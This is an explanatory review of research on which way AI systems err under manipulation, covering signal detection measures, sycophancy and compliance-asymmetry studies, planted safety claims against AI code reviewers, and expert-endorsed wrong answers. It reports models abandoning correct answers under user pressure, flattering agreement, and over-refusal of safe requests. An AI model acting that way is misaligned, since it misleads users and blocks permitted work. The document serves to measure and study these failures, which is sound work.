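# Which way manipulated AI systems err: false alarms, false clearances and undue agreement

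## The two directions of error and how to measure them

A directional failure is a change in an AI system's errors that goes mostly in one direction. For instance, the system starts to miss more of what it should catch but raises no more false alarms than before. This can happen wherever an AI system makes a two-way decision. A program may review code for security holes or grade exam answers, a chatbot may tell people whether they need a doctor tonight, and a chat assistant may keep or drop its answer when the user objects. Accuracy usually falls when people attack these systems, pressure them, or give them material unlike anything in their training, but an accuracy figure doesn't show which way the errors went. The direction is often more useful to anyone who relies on the system, because a missed security hole and a needless warning seldom do equal harm.

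### One vocabulary for two errors

A smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast gives a false positive, and one that stays silent in a fire gives a false negative. "Positive" refers to whatever the device is meant to report, here a fire.

For AI systems, the same mistake can be called a false positive or a false negative, because the meaning of "positive" depends on who built the system. A bug finder is built to report bugs, so approving bad code is a false negative. Approving a bad answer is usually a false positive for a grader, because most graders are built to report correct answers. "False alarm" is also ambiguous. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses it for refusing a safe request, which is an overcautious mistake. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for acting when one should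 not, which is a reckless mistake.

The terms "false clearance" and "false alarm" mean the same thing whatever a system's designers call "positive". A false clearance is passing, approving or playing down something that should have been stopped or escalated. A false alarm is flagging, rejecting or escalating something that was acceptable.

| System | Usual "positive" | False clearance | False alarm |
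|---|---|---|---|
| Bug finder | a bug | approving faulty code | flagging sound code |
| Automated grader | a correct answer | accepting a wrong answer | rejecting a right one |
| Chat assistant facing a risky request | an unsafe request | helping with it | refusing a harmless request |
| Agent deciding whether to act | a warranted action | acting without good reason | holding back when action was right |
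| Medical triage chatbot | an emergency | sending an emergency home | sending a cold to hospital |

The terms "false alarm" and "false clearance" fit conversation a little loosely. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy, so a sycophantic assistant can be said to clear a wrong claim. An assistant that stubbornly rejects a correct objection can be said to raise a false alarm about it. Where these terms sound forced, "undue agreement" is a plainer name for sycophancy.

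### Attacks, social cues and unfamiliar inputs

An attacker designs the input to produce an error in the direction that serves their interests. People who want to slip malicious code past a reviewer want a false clearance, and research has focused on the same error. Liu and Gao (2026) point out in *Trusting the Tool* that earlier adversarial studies of AI code review planted only claims that the code was safe. Those studies could measure how often such claims work, but they had nothing to compare the result with.

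A user can give a social cue without malice, for example by writing "I don't think that's right" or mentioning that most experts disagree. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, define social cues as nudges that add endorsement without adding evidence about the task. An authority cue is a social cue whose endorsement comes from an expert, an institution or a trusted source. Each cue backs one answer, so its direction is known, and researchers want to know whether the model follows it as readily when that answer is wrong as when it is right.

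Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Nobody is trying to cause a particular error, so if most errors still go in one direction, the cause must be the system or the new inputs. In practice the categories of manipulation and shift overlap, because an attacker can forge an expert's opinion, and an odd-looking attack may also be unlike anything in the training data.

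### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory can measure how far a system leans towards one kind of error. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. It treats the system as giving every case a score for how suspicious it looks and flagging those that score above a cut-off. Bad cases score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap, so any cut-off lets some bad cases through and flags some good ones.

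Let H, the hit rate, be the share of bad cases that the system flags, and F, the false-alarm rate, the share of good cases that it flags. The false-clearance rate is then 1 − H. Two formulas turn H and F into the quantities of interest:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, H is 0.9332 and F is 0.3085. Their z-values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' = 2 and c = −0.5.

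The first quantity, d', measures sensitivity, which is how far apart the two groups' scores lie in standard deviations. It does not depend on where the system sets its cut-off. A d' of 0 means the system cannot tell the groups apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the system needs before it raises a flag. At c = 0 the system favours neither answer. Positive values mean more false clearances and fewer false alarms, and negative values mean the reverse. A criterion shift changes c but not d'.

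An invented example shows why the split between false alarms and false clearances matters. Two code checkers each review 100 faulty and 100 sound programs. At first, each flags 84 of the faulty programs and 16 of the sound ones, which is 84% accuracy. Then someone tampers with the inputs, and the accuracy of both falls to 69%.

| | Faulty programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | False clearances | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
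|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkers, before | 84 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Checker with lost sensitivity, after | 69 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Checker with a moved criterion, after | 39 | 1 | 61 | 1 | 69% | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Each checker now makes 62 mistakes. The first has lost sensitivity, so it flags more sound programs and passes more faulty ones. The second separates faulty from sound programs as well as ever, but it has almost stopped flagging, and nearly all its mistakes are faulty programs that it let through. Lowering the cut-off would fix the second checker, but no cut-off would fix the first. The same two problems can be confused in human factory inspectors, who tend to find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, and that the remedies for this would fail if the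 cause were declining sensitivity.

Real models with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. Dong and colleagues compare two small language models on a test of when to call an external tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the success rates on cases that need the tool and cases that don't) are 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it should not.

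Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, found a more lopsided case in a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model flagged 27% of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test set and none of the 28 safe ones. Its sensitivity was a respectable 1.52, but its criterion was +1.35, meaning it was very reluctant to flag buildings. When Zhou pushed the model's internal activity along a direction associated with fear, the share of unsafe buildings it flagged rose to 75.7%. The criterion fell by about 1.5 and sensitivity by about 0.5. The model therefore caught more unsafe buildings because it was readier to flag buildings in general, even though it had become slightly worse at telling unsafe ones from safe ones.

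Instructions can have the same kind of effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models safety instructions at three levels of clarity, from a vague "prioritize safety" to explicit rules with a default for doubtful cases, and tested them on safe and unsafe requests. The average criterion for refusing fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while sensitivity barely changed (2.36 to 2.41, a difference well within chance). Those averages imply that refusals of unsafe requests rose from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4.6% to 5.8%. Someone who counted only the unsafe requests would conclude that clearer instructions had made the models better at spotting danger. The labels are rough, though. A small language model decided what counted as a refusal, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of 105 sampled responses.

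The formulas don't work for a rate of exactly 0 or 1, because its z is infinite. Researchers commonly correct for this by adding half an event to each count and one to each total before dividing. Zhou's model raised no false alarms in 28 chances, so the 1.7% false-alarm rate used to calculate its d' is 0.5/29, a result of the correction. A larger test could change that estimate considerably.

The standard d' also assumes that scores for good and bad cases have equal spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads in language models answering factual questions. If the spreads were equal, a plot of z(H) against z(F) at different cut-offs would be a line with slope 1, but the measured slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and a system has d' = 1.2 when it flags half the good cases. If its cut-off is raised until it flags only 2% of them, and nothing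 else changes, the formula gives d' = 2.0. So a small change in d' alongside a large change in c is weak evidence that sensitivity changed.

Dong and colleagues add that c depends on a benchmark's mix of examples and has no common zero point across benchmarks. It is therefore fairly safe to compare one system's c before and after a manipulation on the same items, but not to compare a code reviewer's c with a triage chatbot's. The value of c also includes any label bias, meaning a model's preference for one answer option, such as "no" or "safe", regardless of the case it is judging.

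### What a fair directional test needs

To test whether a model gives in more easily to reassurance than to warnings, a researcher has to push it in both directions. Kim and Flanigan argue, in the case of social pressure, that if every nudge is misleading, a model that never changes its answer can look just like one that changes it only when it should. They therefore nudged models both towards the benchmark's answer and away from it. They also split the right answers evenly between the two options, so that a habit of picking option A would not be mistaken for judgement. Liu and Gao did the equivalent for code, using false claims that a missing safety check exists and false claims that an existing check is missing.

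Measuring the effect of pressure requires a neutral baseline, because models change some answers even when nobody has told them anything. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models to double-check their answers, with no hint of what the answer might be. The models changed 10.3% of their right answers and corrected 7.6% of their wrong ones. Without the baseline, those changes would be counted as the effect of pressure. When Hu and Qu instead inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker attached, 66.5% of right answers flipped. Six lines asserting the right answer corrected 63.1% of wrong ones. After subtracting the baseline, the increases are nearly equal, at 56.2 and 55.5 percentage points.

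*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers and a third colleague, reached a very different result. It drew on the same pool of questions and showed four models the answers of six simulated peers. Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful changes by only 18.8. But the baseline was a divided group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was therefore already the most common, and models shown this group corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers, which left less for a unanimous group to add. In Hu and Qu's later experiment, the closest equivalent was named peers with mildly hedged opinions, compared with a plain request to double-check. The two rises there were nearly equal, at 56.5 and 55.8 points. The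 sets of models differ somewhat, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference between the two results, but it clearly explains much of it.

The choice of neutral baseline also affects the result. Hu and Qu tried six reminders with no new information, such as "Please review the question carefully", and these flipped 19.7% of right answers and corrected 9.6% of wrong ones. Compared with the reminders, the speakerless assertions flipped 46.8 percentage points more of the right answers and corrected 53.5 points more of the wrong ones, so the models now look easier to correct than to mislead. The tightest control changes as little as possible. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay a conversation with only the user's objection deleted. Liu and Gao compare each false note about a piece of code with a true note about the same operation, so that the effect of simply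 having a note cancels out.

Wording matters for the same reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) observes that each sycophancy benchmark has its own fixed number of turns, form of pushback and choice of whether to name an answer, all treated as incidental details. These details can account for most of the result. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users on the test's contested topics 93% of the time when the prompt cast it as a casual friend, 5% when it had no role, and 2% when it was cast as an expert giving an honest assessment.

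A flip rate is the share of answers that change after a manipulation. It should be reported separately for answers that were right at first and those that were wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right, then changes 16 answers under pushback. Its score falls to 64 if all 16 were originally right and rises to 96 if all 16 were wrong, but the overall flip rate is 16% in both cases. Huang and Zhang criticize the overall rate because it counts corrections and capitulations alike.

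Splitting results by whether the model's first answer was right introduces regression to the mean. A model may answer a hard question correctly six times in ten. If its first answer is right, the question is counted as "initially right", but any second try has a 40% chance of being wrong, with or without pressure. Liu and Gao saw this effect when they sorted flips by the model's first verdict. Prompt changes that carried no content produced flip rates similar to those of their false notes, and they dropped the explanation they had been testing. A neutral second try, counted separately for right and wrong first answers, removes most of the problem. It does not make the two groups equally hard, as Qu and colleagues concede about their own comparison, since the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

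### Ceilings

The last requirement is that the rate needs room to move in both directions. A ceiling effect occurs when a rate is already so near 0% or 100% that a manipulation cannot push it much further that way. If a reviewer flags 950 of 1,000 programs, a note claiming danger and a note claiming safety can be equally persuasive, each moving the criterion by one standard deviation, and still have unequal effects on the number of flags. The warning raises it to 996, while the reassurance lowers it to 741. Changes of 46 and 209 make the reviewer look four or five times as susceptible to reassurance, but the difference comes entirely from its starting rate. Had it flagged 500 programs to begin with, the same notes would have produced 841 and 159 flags, a change of 341 in each direction.

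Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in Qu and colleagues' experiment, is a real example. When its peers were unanimously wrong, its rate of harmful changes rose 91 points, from 4.1% to 95.5%. When they were unanimously right, its rate of helpful changes rose 43 points, from 55.6% to 98.2%. But helpful changes could have risen by only 44 points, and both rises used up about 95% of the available room. For all four models together, harmful changes rose by 56% of the available room and helpful changes by 28%, so the ceiling does not explain away the combined result. The tilted baseline and the harder questions remain possible explanations.

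Ratings near the top of a scale have little room to rise, and this ceiling alone could explain why they tend to fall. Researchers can check for this by excluding those ratings and repeating the analysis. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did so for AI judges whose ratings on a five-point scale tended to fall after they saw an earlier score. With ratings near the top excluded, 50 of 60 effects were still negative, with a mean of −0.23 points.

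*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests an old sales trick, in which someone makes an outrageous request and, once refused, makes a smaller one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the trick lowered compliance. The model already complied every time on 26 of the 60 requests, where compliance could only fall, but it also fell by 13.5 points on the other 34. However, this check used the same noisy runs to pick the 34 requests and to measure their starting level, so regression to the mean can distort the result. When the analysis used separate runs for the two steps, the effect was only marginal.

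### Pooled attack success rates

Security researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack worked. When an attack can cause errors in both directions, combining them into one rate hides which kind is more likely and makes the result depend on the mix of cases in the test set. For example, an attack might reverse a code reviewer's verdict on 60% of faulty programs and 10% of sound ones. On a test set of 900 faulty and 100 sound programs, it would succeed 550 times, a rate of 55%. On a set of 100 faulty and 900 sound programs, it would succeed only 150 times, a rate of 15%, although neither the attack nor the reviewer had changed. The separate rates of 60% and 10% would be the same on both test sets.

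The number of tries also distorts the total. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one method got 392 attempts per request and the other got only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A directional test has the same flaw if it searches hard for a wording that suppresses alarms but tries only one wording meant to provoke them.

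Somebody also has to decide whether each attack worked, and that judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. If an attack succeeds with probability α, the expected measured rate is the judge's hit rate times α plus its false-positive rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks on the first system and 76% on the second, while counting 30% and 16% of the failed attacks as successes. A measured difference between false clearances and false alarms can arise in the same way if the judge recognises one more easily than the other.

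## Chat assistants told that their answer is wrong

A chat assistant that changes its answer because a user says it is wrong can correct an error or introduce one. A progressive flip is a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and a regressive flip is the reverse.

SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, was an early attempt to count both kinds of flip. It asks a model maths and medical questions and then disputes the answers at four levels of strength. According to *FIGS* (2026), the weakest is plain contradiction, and the stronger ones add a claim of expertise, then a justification, then a made-up citation. The overall sycophancy rate was near 58%, according to *PARROT* (2025), but most of the changes were progressive, meaning that the model corrected a wrong answer. *FIGS* criticises SycEval for combining the two kinds in one total.

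### Wording and room to think

SycEval's maths questions produced more changes when the objection came before the model's answer (61.75%) than when it came after (56.52%). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found a flaw in this comparison. At the two weakest levels, only the early objection names a rival answer. When the later objection named one too, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests on small open models. Naming an answer also changed the balance between the two kinds of flip:

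| Model and objection | Regressive flips | Progressive flips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no answer named | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, answer named | 43.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, no answer named | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, answer named | 1.0% | 42.4% |

When a user says only that its answer is wrong, Qwen2.5-3B loses right answers at a higher rate than it corrects wrong ones. If the user also names an answer, the correction rate is higher. This is partly because a model told only that its answer is wrong still has to find the right one. Each group has only about 40 questions, but the gaps are large.

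SycEval adds a request for a short reply to the objection so that replies are easy to grade. Moving the same words into the original question cut Llama-3.1-8B's regressive flips from 54.7% to 42.8% and left its progressive flips almost unchanged, but had no detectable effect on Qwen3-4B's overall rate of giving way.

Short replies may also keep a model from correcting its mistakes. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged Qwen3-4B's answers and varied the length limit on its replies. With a limit of 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly after the challenge. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers and accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

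Whether challenges improve a model's accuracy depends on how often it was right to begin with. Suppose it answers a share p of questions correctly, abandons a share h of those answers when challenged, and corrects a share b of its wrong answers. Its accuracy then changes by (1 − p)b − ph, which is positive only if b/h exceeds p/(1 − p). A model that is right 80% of the time has four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so challenges improve its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

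Huang and Zhang looked at what models do with the extra space. The models had to trace two counters through a short program and judge whether the result passed a threshold. When a fairly confident opinion opposed its answer, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It did so by recalculating. Only 15% of its replies showed numerical work when there was no pushback, but 70–91% did under most of the civil objections, and the great majority of those ended on the right answer. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it replied to pushback without showing any work, it switched sides 98% of the time.

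The same experiments suggest that "sycophantic" is too broad a label for a model. On moral questions, the ranking of ten models by how much they shifted when the user stated an opposing opinion was essentially unrelated to their ranking when the user merely questioned the answer.

### Compliance Asymmetry

Kim and Flanigan compared helpful and harmful influence on a larger scale, with nine models and 972,000 responses. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels everyday moral judgements as right or wrong. Each model first answered a question alone, then answered it again with a note before it claiming that experts or most respondents favoured one option. The notes came in three strengths and supported either the benchmark's answer or the other option. The experiment measures deference to a claim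 in the prompt, not to a user who disputes the model's answer in conversation.

The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially right answers that a misleading nudge turns wrong. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that a helpful nudge turns right. Compliance Asymmetry is their ratio, A = BCR/HCR. A value above 1 means that the model changes its wrong answers under helpful nudges more readily than its right answers under misleading ones. These are the results for strong nudges and ordinary instructions:

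| Model | Factual accuracy before nudge | Factual HCR | Factual BCR | Factual A | Moral HCR | Moral BCR | Moral A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 6.4% | 20.9% | 3.26 | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 33.4% | 48.3% | 1.43 | 68.2% | 62.4% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.6% | 8.3% | 20.8% | 2.43 | 10.4% | 12.4% | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 47.1% | 60.6% | 1.32 | 38.2% | 36.5% | 0.96 |
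| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.0% | 67.9% | 71.1% | 1.05 | 11.5% | 12.5% | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 0.97 | 67.9% | 62.2% | 0.92 |
| Mistral-24B | 74.3% | 25.1% | 54.5% | 2.25 | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% | 0.75 | 43.4% | 44.5% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 26.6% | 22.3% | 0.85 | 36.0% | 39.7% | 1.12 |
| Mean | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

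On factual questions, the mean A is 1.58, but dividing the average BCR (40.2%) by the average HCR (31.8%) gives only 1.26. The results differ because the mean A weights every model's ratio equally, while models with higher rates have more influence on the ratio of the averages. For example, GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-1B have ratios of 3.26 and 1.05, which average 2.16. Averaging their rates first gives a BCR of 46.0% and an HCR of 37.2%, a ratio of 1.24, because Llama's rates are much higher than GPT-4o's. Both figures are valid, but the mean of 1.58 describes few of the models well, since the median is 1.32 and three of the nine models are below 1.

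Subtracting the rates avoids this problem. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measures correction selectivity, the rate of correct updates minus the rate of harmful flips. On Kim and Flanigan's factual results, Mistral-24B scores 29.4 points by this measure and GPT-4o scores 14.5, although GPT-4o has the higher A. A high A also doesn't guarantee that nudges help. If every nudge opposed GPT-4o's first answer, the rates in the table imply that its accuracy would fall from 84.7% to about 82.5%.

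Kim and Flanigan interpret the factual result as a sign that models filter pressure by its direction. A simpler explanation is that models favor their wrong answers by smaller margins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates the push a suggestion gives an option from the lead the model's own answer already had. The suggested option can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If wrong answers tend to have smaller leads, the same push will overturn more of them, and A will exceed 1 even if the model cannot tell good advice from bad.

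An experiment in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The suggested answer was always wrong, whether the model's first answer had been right or wrong, so there was no good advice to recognise. All six models still followed the suggestion more often when their first answer had been wrong. When the suggestion came from "a Stanford professor" and the models answered without written reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it on 16.0% of questions it had got right and 36.6% of those it had got wrong. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 21.8% and 34.8%. The ratio of the two rates averages about 1.4 across the six models, close to Kim and Flanigan's factual A of 1.35 for expert endorsements, with all models pooled. The match may be partly luck, because the models and question formats differ, but weakly held wrong answers could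 account for much of the factual asymmetry. They would also help explain why A rises with factual accuracy, since better models may hold their right answers more firmly.

### Whether moral compliance is direction-blind

On moral questions, average BCR and HCR were almost equal (36.8% and 37.1%), and the mean A was 1.04. Kim and Flanigan call this direction-blind compliance. They suggest that models can check a factual nudge against some internal reference but have no comparable reference for moral questions.

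Before any nudge, the models' moral accuracy averaged 50.3%, and no model scored above 53.4%. Random guessing would score about 50%, because there are two options and the labels are evenly split. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, sorting them into "right" and "wrong" is like sorting them at random. The nudge opposes the model's first answer in both groups, so answers in both should switch at about the same rate. A will then be close to 1 whether the model follows 5% of nudges or 95%.

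A model that scored 50% by always choosing option A could still hold that choice less firmly when the label is B, which would push the ratio above 1. The observed ratio is therefore some evidence against hidden knowledge of the labels. But it doesn't show that models have moral knowledge and fail to use it under pressure, because the results don't show that they knew the benchmark's answers.

Kim and Flanigan's confidence check does not answer this objection. Among answers to which a model gave more than 90% probability, misleading nudges overturned 41.2% on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. This suggests that lower confidence does not fully explain why moral answers are easier to overturn. But the check covers only seven of the nine models, and because it reports only HCR, it cannot show whether helpful and misleading nudges have different effects. A model can also be very confident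 in an answer unrelated to the label.

Their consensus check keeps only questions on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. On this subset, moral A was 0.94 and factual A was 1.77. But the reported counts imply that the models' moral accuracy was still only 51%. They also imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions (67%) passed the filter, compared with about 18% if the models had guessed independently between two options. So the models may have shared a preference for one option, or understood the questions in a common way that did not match the labels. In either case, whether an answer counted as right or wrong was still close to arbitrary. A better test would use moral questions that models answer well above chance before any nudge. Huang and Zhang also draw on ETHICS, but they measure only whether the verdict changes and do not treat the labels as the truth.

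The same objection applies to the prompting experiments. Asking for brief reasoning raised moral HCR to 50.7% and BCR to 51.0%, while telling models to judge independently lowered them to 16.3% and 17.2%. If the labels are arbitrary, anything that makes a model more or less compliant will move both rates together. The factual results are more informative. Asking for brief reasoning lowered A to 1.18, and telling models to judge independently raised it to 1.95.

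Kim and Flanigan found that brief reasoning also raised factual HCR, from 31.8% to 47.4%. Feng and colleagues, however, found that reasoning usually made models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Qwen-2.5-7B, for instance, abandoned right answers for the user's wrong guess 38.3% of the time without reasoning and 8.2% with it. Kim and Flanigan allowed only one or two sentences of reasoning, but that limit probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because HCR rose further, from 32% to 56%, when they removed it for GPT-4o on moral questions with expert nudges.

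### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

An assistant that never changed its answer would avoid every regressive flip, but it would also reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how four small open models responded to unsupported challenges and to valid corrections. When a model's first answer was right, they suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" They call giving way to this challenge unsupported yielding. When the first answer was wrong, they supplied a reference note that supported the right one. They call correcting the answer in this case rational updating.

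| Model | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating when the user states the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

These are averages over four sets of questions. Both Llama models gave up right answers when pressed without evidence more often than they corrected wrong ones when given the evidence. Qwen3-8B resisted pressure much better and corrected wrong answers only slightly less often, so the two abilities don't necessarily go together across models. "Rational" is a generous name, though, because every note was accurate. A model that copied any note it saw would score well, so the experiment cannot show whether these models would reject a false one.

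Ma and colleagues then tried to stop the yielding with preference training, which gives a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. The preferred replies kept a right answer under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 at least one of the two updating rates also fell. The clearest damage was to Llama-3.1-8B on a true-or-false fact-checking task, where yielding fell by 32.9 points and updating on reference notes fell by 53.7. Training only on examples of good updating could raise both updating and yielding. On maths problems, it raised the same model's updating by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7.

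Some of the nine declines are very small, and the trade-off isn't universal. On questions about obscure people and places, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by 9.6. Training on both goals together also helped, although at least one measure still got worse in 7 of the 16 combinations.

To find out why the behaviours are hard to separate, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and attention head (a component that moves information between words) contributed when pressure or evidence shifted the balance between the right answer and a wrong one. Depending on the model and task, 38–90% of the 50 neurons that mattered most for yielding were also among the 50 that mattered most for updating. Random selection would give an overlap of less than 0.03%. The average changes that pressure and evidence caused in the models' internal activity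 also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.40 and 0.84.

Copying the activity of the top 5,000 components from a run with feedback into a run without it reproduced 63–85% of the shift between answers, so these components affect the outcome. But random selection is a weak baseline for the overlap, because both measurements compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that has none. Some shared components may respond to any second message, or help to produce any change of answer. A neutral follow-up would have been a better control. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) provides separate evidence of a link, because pruning, which removes parts of a model, reduced both helpful and harmful flips in nearly every condition.

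If the components overlap, an adjustment aimed at one behaviour will tend to affect the other. Ma and colleagues removed the part the two directions shared before steering the models with them. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, but the gains were modest.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, let three Chinese models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". When the user stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "uncertain". Counting only the changes from right to wrong would miss the larger group. Telling models to judge the facts independently raised accuracy by up to 7.2 points for Qwen but did not raise it for DeepSeek or Doubao. In some cases this instruction reduced agreement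 with the false belief but also turned more right answers into "uncertain".

### Where in training the tendency arises

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example conversations before giving it preference training. Two studies from 2026 tested models at each stage, and both found that sycophancy begins before preference training. Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy because the people who rate replies tend to like agreement.

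Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families. Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected in conversation without giving a reason. Every later version dropped right answers more often than its base model. The released models gave up more than half of their least firmly held right answers and 6–52% of their most firmly held ones.

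Later training also made the models much firmer, with leads roughly two to twenty times as large. A firmer model flips less often when a claim appears in the prompt, even if it gives the claim just as much weight, but its wrong answers are also harder to correct. This firmness protected the models much less in conversation. Of the questions they had got right, the later versions followed "I think the answer is X" on 12–52% when it appeared in the prompt and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo-2 gave up all of its most firmly held answers, while Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter.

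Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran SycEval on three open models, including Tülu 3, which Yao and colleagues also tested. They got a different result from Yao and colleagues for base models, which had the highest regressive flip rates, at 59–78%. The rates fell to 51–61% after fine-tuning on conversations. Preference training lowered the rate further in two models and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Yao and colleagues read a single letter from multiple-choice answers, while SycEval uses open questions and increasingly forceful rebuttals. SycEval also has no control without the objection, as Huang and Zhang note, so some of the base models' regressive flips may be unstable answers that would have changed without any pressure.

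Yang and colleagues also ran two tests of agreement with users' opinions and self-image. Across all three tests and models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Preference training may still contribute in other ways. In all three models' preference data, the preferred replies matched an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones did. Much of the fine-tuning data came from leading AI models that had already gone through preference training, so the new models may have picked up sycophancy from that data before their own preference training began.

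## Wrong answers endorsed by experts

A wrong answer can also come with a claim of authority. A search result may attribute it to a "verified source", or a user may write that a doctor recommended it. A model that adopts the answer is relying only on the source's standing. That can be sensible if the source is good, but it also lets anyone who can fake that authority steer the model's response.

### Truth margin and push

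De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured both whether an endorsement changes a model's answer and how far it shifts the model's preference. They tested 56 versions of open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each question paired a true answer with a plausible false one, and the researchers kept only questions on which the model already preferred the true answer. They then added one of 13 kinds of social framing.

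A model's truth margin is the strength of its preference for the true option before any framing:

S0 = log P(true) − log P(false)

The push, ΔS, is the change in that margin once the framing is there. A negative ΔS means that the model moved towards the false option. The answer flips only if the margin falls below zero, so −ΔS has to be larger than S0. Some invented numbers, with natural logarithms, show how this works:

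| Truth margin | P(true) before | Push towards the false option | Margin after | P(true) after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% | stays |
| 2 | 88% | 3 | −1 | 27% | flips |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 1 | 73% | stays |

A push of 3 overturns the answer if the model initially gave the correct answer a probability of 88%, but not if it gave it 98%. A low flip rate can therefore mean that endorsements barely move the model, or that it was already very sure of the truth. Yao and colleagues use the same idea when they distinguish a suggestion's push from an answer's lead.

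### Which endorsements move models most

These are the average flip rates across all the models:

| Framing | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| A domain expert backs the false answer | 55% |
| The user is very sure of the false answer | 47% |
| A random person backs the false answer | 46% |
| The user offers a reward for the false answer | 33% |
| A majority backs the false answer | 21% |
| The user believes the false answer but is very unsure | 17% |
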